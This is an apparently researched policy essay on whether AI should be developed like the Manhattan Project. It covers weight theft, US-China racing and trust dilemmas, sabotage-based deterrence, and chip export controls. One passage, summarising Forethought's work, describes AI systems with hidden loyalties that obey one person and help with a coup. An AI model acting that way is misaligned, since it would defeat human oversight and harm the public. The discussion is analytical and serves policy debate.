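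On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Unlike the Manhattan Project, the force will not work as a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, which also says that it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the federal government's role. That puts the deadline at the start of February 2027. Clayton has already rejected a pause. In Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* he argues that existing consumer protection and product liability laws can deal with harms from AI, and he compares the task to promoting both aviation and air safety. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar double duty until Congress split the agency.

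Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high," according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). By "first," he meant that the United States would be ahead of China. On this view, it hardly matters whether an agency or a company gives the United States its lead, so a government can strongly value a national lead without wanting to develop anything itself.

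Some of the companies now want AI controlled more tightly than the government does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for a law that would cover risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, limits on how fast AI may be used to improve AI, and control over the pace of development. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that he also proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one, and suggests that the government could have power to block training or release. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, under which companies would have to prove their safeguards before each further step. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on the subject, Congress had passed no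 new law.

Anthropic and OpenAI are asking for rules even though they have a great deal at stake, which complicates the argument that governments must write the rules before companies have money at stake. But they want rules that they can afford. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because a large company can absorb the fixed costs and a small one cannot. The objection is fair if the rules cover small developers of specialised models, but less so if they apply only to the most capable systems. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's lead, which the company hopes will draw others towards better safety practices, also draws them into going faster, a tension Amodei admits.

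Leading in AI has also given companies some say over what the military does. OpenAI's contracts with the Pentagon forbid using its technology to direct autonomous weapons or conduct domestic mass surveillance, according to Broadband Breakfast. Szilard's patents gave him no such influence over the Manhattan Project. OpenAI might do no better against a determined government, which can change the law.

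### The case for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a state AI programme in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the American government to be running some form of project to build superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. Superintelligence is AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks. He thought it would give whoever had it first a decisive military advantage, and that no company should hold that advantage and no rival state should get it first.

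In the same year, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches human ability in every area. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) also argues for state control, but from the opposite political direction, because he objects to leaving something so dangerous to a few very rich men. The R Street Institute opposes state control in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control, always in the name of safety, jobs or sharing the wealth.

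Aschenbrenner's most persuasive argument is about theft. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. A company can protect them against criminals, but probably not against a hostile state's intelligence service. UA.News reports that Anthropic recently fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its own systems, which shows that it takes the problem seriously and had much to fix.

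Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, answer that a government project would leak too, as the original one did. They add that extreme security might put off the best researchers, and that gathering everyone and everything in one place would make the project easier to destroy in a single attack. These are real costs, but they do not show that a government would protect the weights no better than companies do. Suppose that each of five companies has a 10 percent chance of losing its weights in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is

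1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 percent

A single project would be safer even if it attracted so much more spying that its risk of theft was 30 percent. Considering only theft, Aschenbrenner seems to have the stronger argument, provided that the companies would stop work and that a theft from the government would be no worse than one from a company.

His other main argument is that a comfortable lead over China would give the United States time to make the technology safe. Katzke and Futerman accept his assumptions for the sake of argument and try to show that they undermine his conclusion. If superintelligence would let one state dominate all others, rivals of the United States would see an American project as a threat to their survival. They could try to steal the results, and if they succeeded, the lead would disappear. If they could not steal them, they might attack the data centres before the project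 finished.

The United States could avoid this danger only if its rivals did not understand what was coming, did not know how far the project had got, or thought that they would win themselves. If rivals did not understand what was coming, there would be no reason to race. They would probably know how far the project had got, because it would need so many buildings, chips and people. And they would expect to win only if the race were so close that nobody had time to spare for safety.

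This is a strong reply, but it depends on rivals being willing to risk war. The Soviet Union did not attack the American bomb plants in the 1940s, though it had no practical means of doing so. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but neither superpower bombed the other's reactors. States have attacked weak countries' projects and tolerated those of strong ones. This suggests that China might steal the technology and speed up its own work rather than attack, though the theft and faster work would still use up the lead.

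### Would both sides hold back?

Katzke and Futerman go on to argue that the United States and China could agree not to build superintelligence. They describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, but prefers to race if the other races. In their illustration each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. If p is the chance that the other side holds back, holding back is better when

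10p > 2p + (1 − p)

or when p is above one ninth. On these numbers a little trust is enough, so inspections could be far from perfect.

The result depends heavily on how much a side expects to gain by racing alone. If racing alone is worth 9 instead of 2, each side will hold back only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the other will too. If it is worth more than 10, each side races whatever the other does. Aschenbrenner and his critics therefore disagree mostly about this value, which depends on how likely the winner is to lose control of what it built.

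Katzke and Futerman give another example that is less encouraging for their case. In it, the United States thinks that building superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of ending in disaster, and that if it abstains, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which it considers as bad as the disaster. A government that cares only about national survival would then build it. To abstain, it would have to be more than 90 percent sure that China would too. If the risks of war and the abuse of power at home raised the danger of its own project to 40 percent, it would only have to be 60 percent sure. An agreement looks easy or almost impossible depending on risks that nobody can measure, although clearer evidence that the systems are hard to control would make one easier.

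*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on threats rather than trust to stop any state from seeking dominance through AI. They expect that a state which saw a rival attempting this would sabotage the attempt, first by spying and covert interference, then by cyber attack, and as a last resort by bombing data centres. Because every major power could do this, none could expect its own attempt to succeed. They call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and they oppose an American Manhattan Project for AI because it would invite such sabotage.

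Their scheme is attractive because it needs no treaty. But nuclear deterrence works after both sides have the weapon, and relies on the threat of retaliation for an act that everybody can recognise. Sabotage would have to come before the weapon exists, based on a guess about how close a rival is to building it. A government could act too late to stop its rival, or so early that it attacks another country's ordinary industry. Hendrycks and his co-authors answer that governments can set out the steps of escalation in advance and build data centres away from cities. This would reduce the damage from a mistake, but governments still wouldn't know which training run to stop.

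### One project or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, considers whether Western companies' efforts should be merged. Merging them would end the race among the companies, but it might alarm China and speed up the international race. It might improve security, though it would also create a more tempting target. It would more clearly concentrate power, since one project with no competitors would give whoever ran it far more influence than any company has now. Forethought leaned against merging mainly for this reason.

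Its later paper *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains why that influence could be dangerous. Anyone who wants to seize a state today needs soldiers, officials and engineers, and many of them may refuse. AI systems could do their work and obey one person. They might also have hidden loyalties, or give a few people exclusive use of abilities that help with a coup. Katzke and Futerman similarly dispute the claim that an American project would protect democracy, because a system strong enough to defeat foreign armies would also give its controllers an advantage over everyone else in the United States.

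Supporters of a state project can answer that a company's chief executive is not elected either, whereas a government has courts, a legislature and elections. This is a good reply if the project is subject to all three. The Manhattan Project wasn't, since most members of Congress did not know what they were funding. A second project run in secret and in a hurry would probably have the same defects. Several companies at least check one another, because each has reasons to expose what the others do wrong. If one company pulled far ahead, that check would disappear, and the public would have no vote over what the company did.

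### How far the nuclear comparison goes

AI differs from nuclear weapons most clearly in how easily it can be copied. Someone who stole a model's weights would need only enough chips to run it, and could copy the weights to any number of machines. Someone who stole a bomb design would still need fissile material for every bomb they built.

A competitor may not have to break in, because it can train its own model on a better one's answers, a method known as distillation. The congressional investigators accuse Chinese developers of doing this through false accounts, according to Yeni Şafak. Distillation transfers only some abilities, so its use does not prove that China could not advance without it. Still, the lead of 6 to 12 months that Amodei gives is within Ord's range for how long even a project as secure as Los Alamos could keep its main ideas secret. A government that hoped to use an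 AI lead to prepare the world would have much less time than the United States had between 1945 and 1949.

Chips are the nearest thing in AI to fissile material because they are expensive, few companies can make the best ones, and the largest developers need huge numbers of them. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on China's attempt to control AI technology from the chips upwards. According to UA.News' *US Commission*, the report says that Chinese manufacturers still lag behind Nvidia and other American companies, and that American export controls are the main reason for the large gap in computing power. Restricted access to chips therefore slows China down, as the shortage of uranium ore slowed the Soviet Union.

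Access to chips is harder to control than access to enriched uranium, though. Chinese companies used Nvidia chips remotely through data centres in countries such as Malaysia, whereas nobody could use American plutonium from abroad. The Department of Commerce issued a rule against this remote use only in November 2026. Chips are also ordinary commercial goods that companies buy in very large numbers, and better methods may reduce how many a developer needs, much as the centrifuge reduced the size of an enrichment plant. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that either such improvements or training spread over many sites would make control harder.

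AI's civilian value also makes the politics harder. Unlike nuclear technology in 1946, AI already has customers throughout the economy, and a government that seized or closed the leading companies would take away something voters and businesses use every day. Katzke and Futerman draw on research finding that arms control works best when the military version of a technology is easy to tell from the civilian one and is not integrated into the rest of the economy. They accept that AI in general fails both tests, but think a superintelligence project would pass them. That seems doubtful while companies lead, because their most ambitious training runs produce their next commercial products, and a company might cross the dangerous threshold while making something to sell.

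Satellites can find a very large data centre more easily than a centrifuge plant, but they can't show whether its machines are answering customers' questions, training a harmless model or training a dangerous one. A uranium inspector can measure enrichment from a sample, whereas an AI inspector would need access to the training itself, and so to secrets worth stealing. A similar problem helped to defeat the Baruch Plan. Amodei's proposal to give evaluators the same access as employees would deal with this inside American companies, where the law could require it. China would have to agree to any such inspections there, and would presumably want to send its own inspectors to American companies in return.
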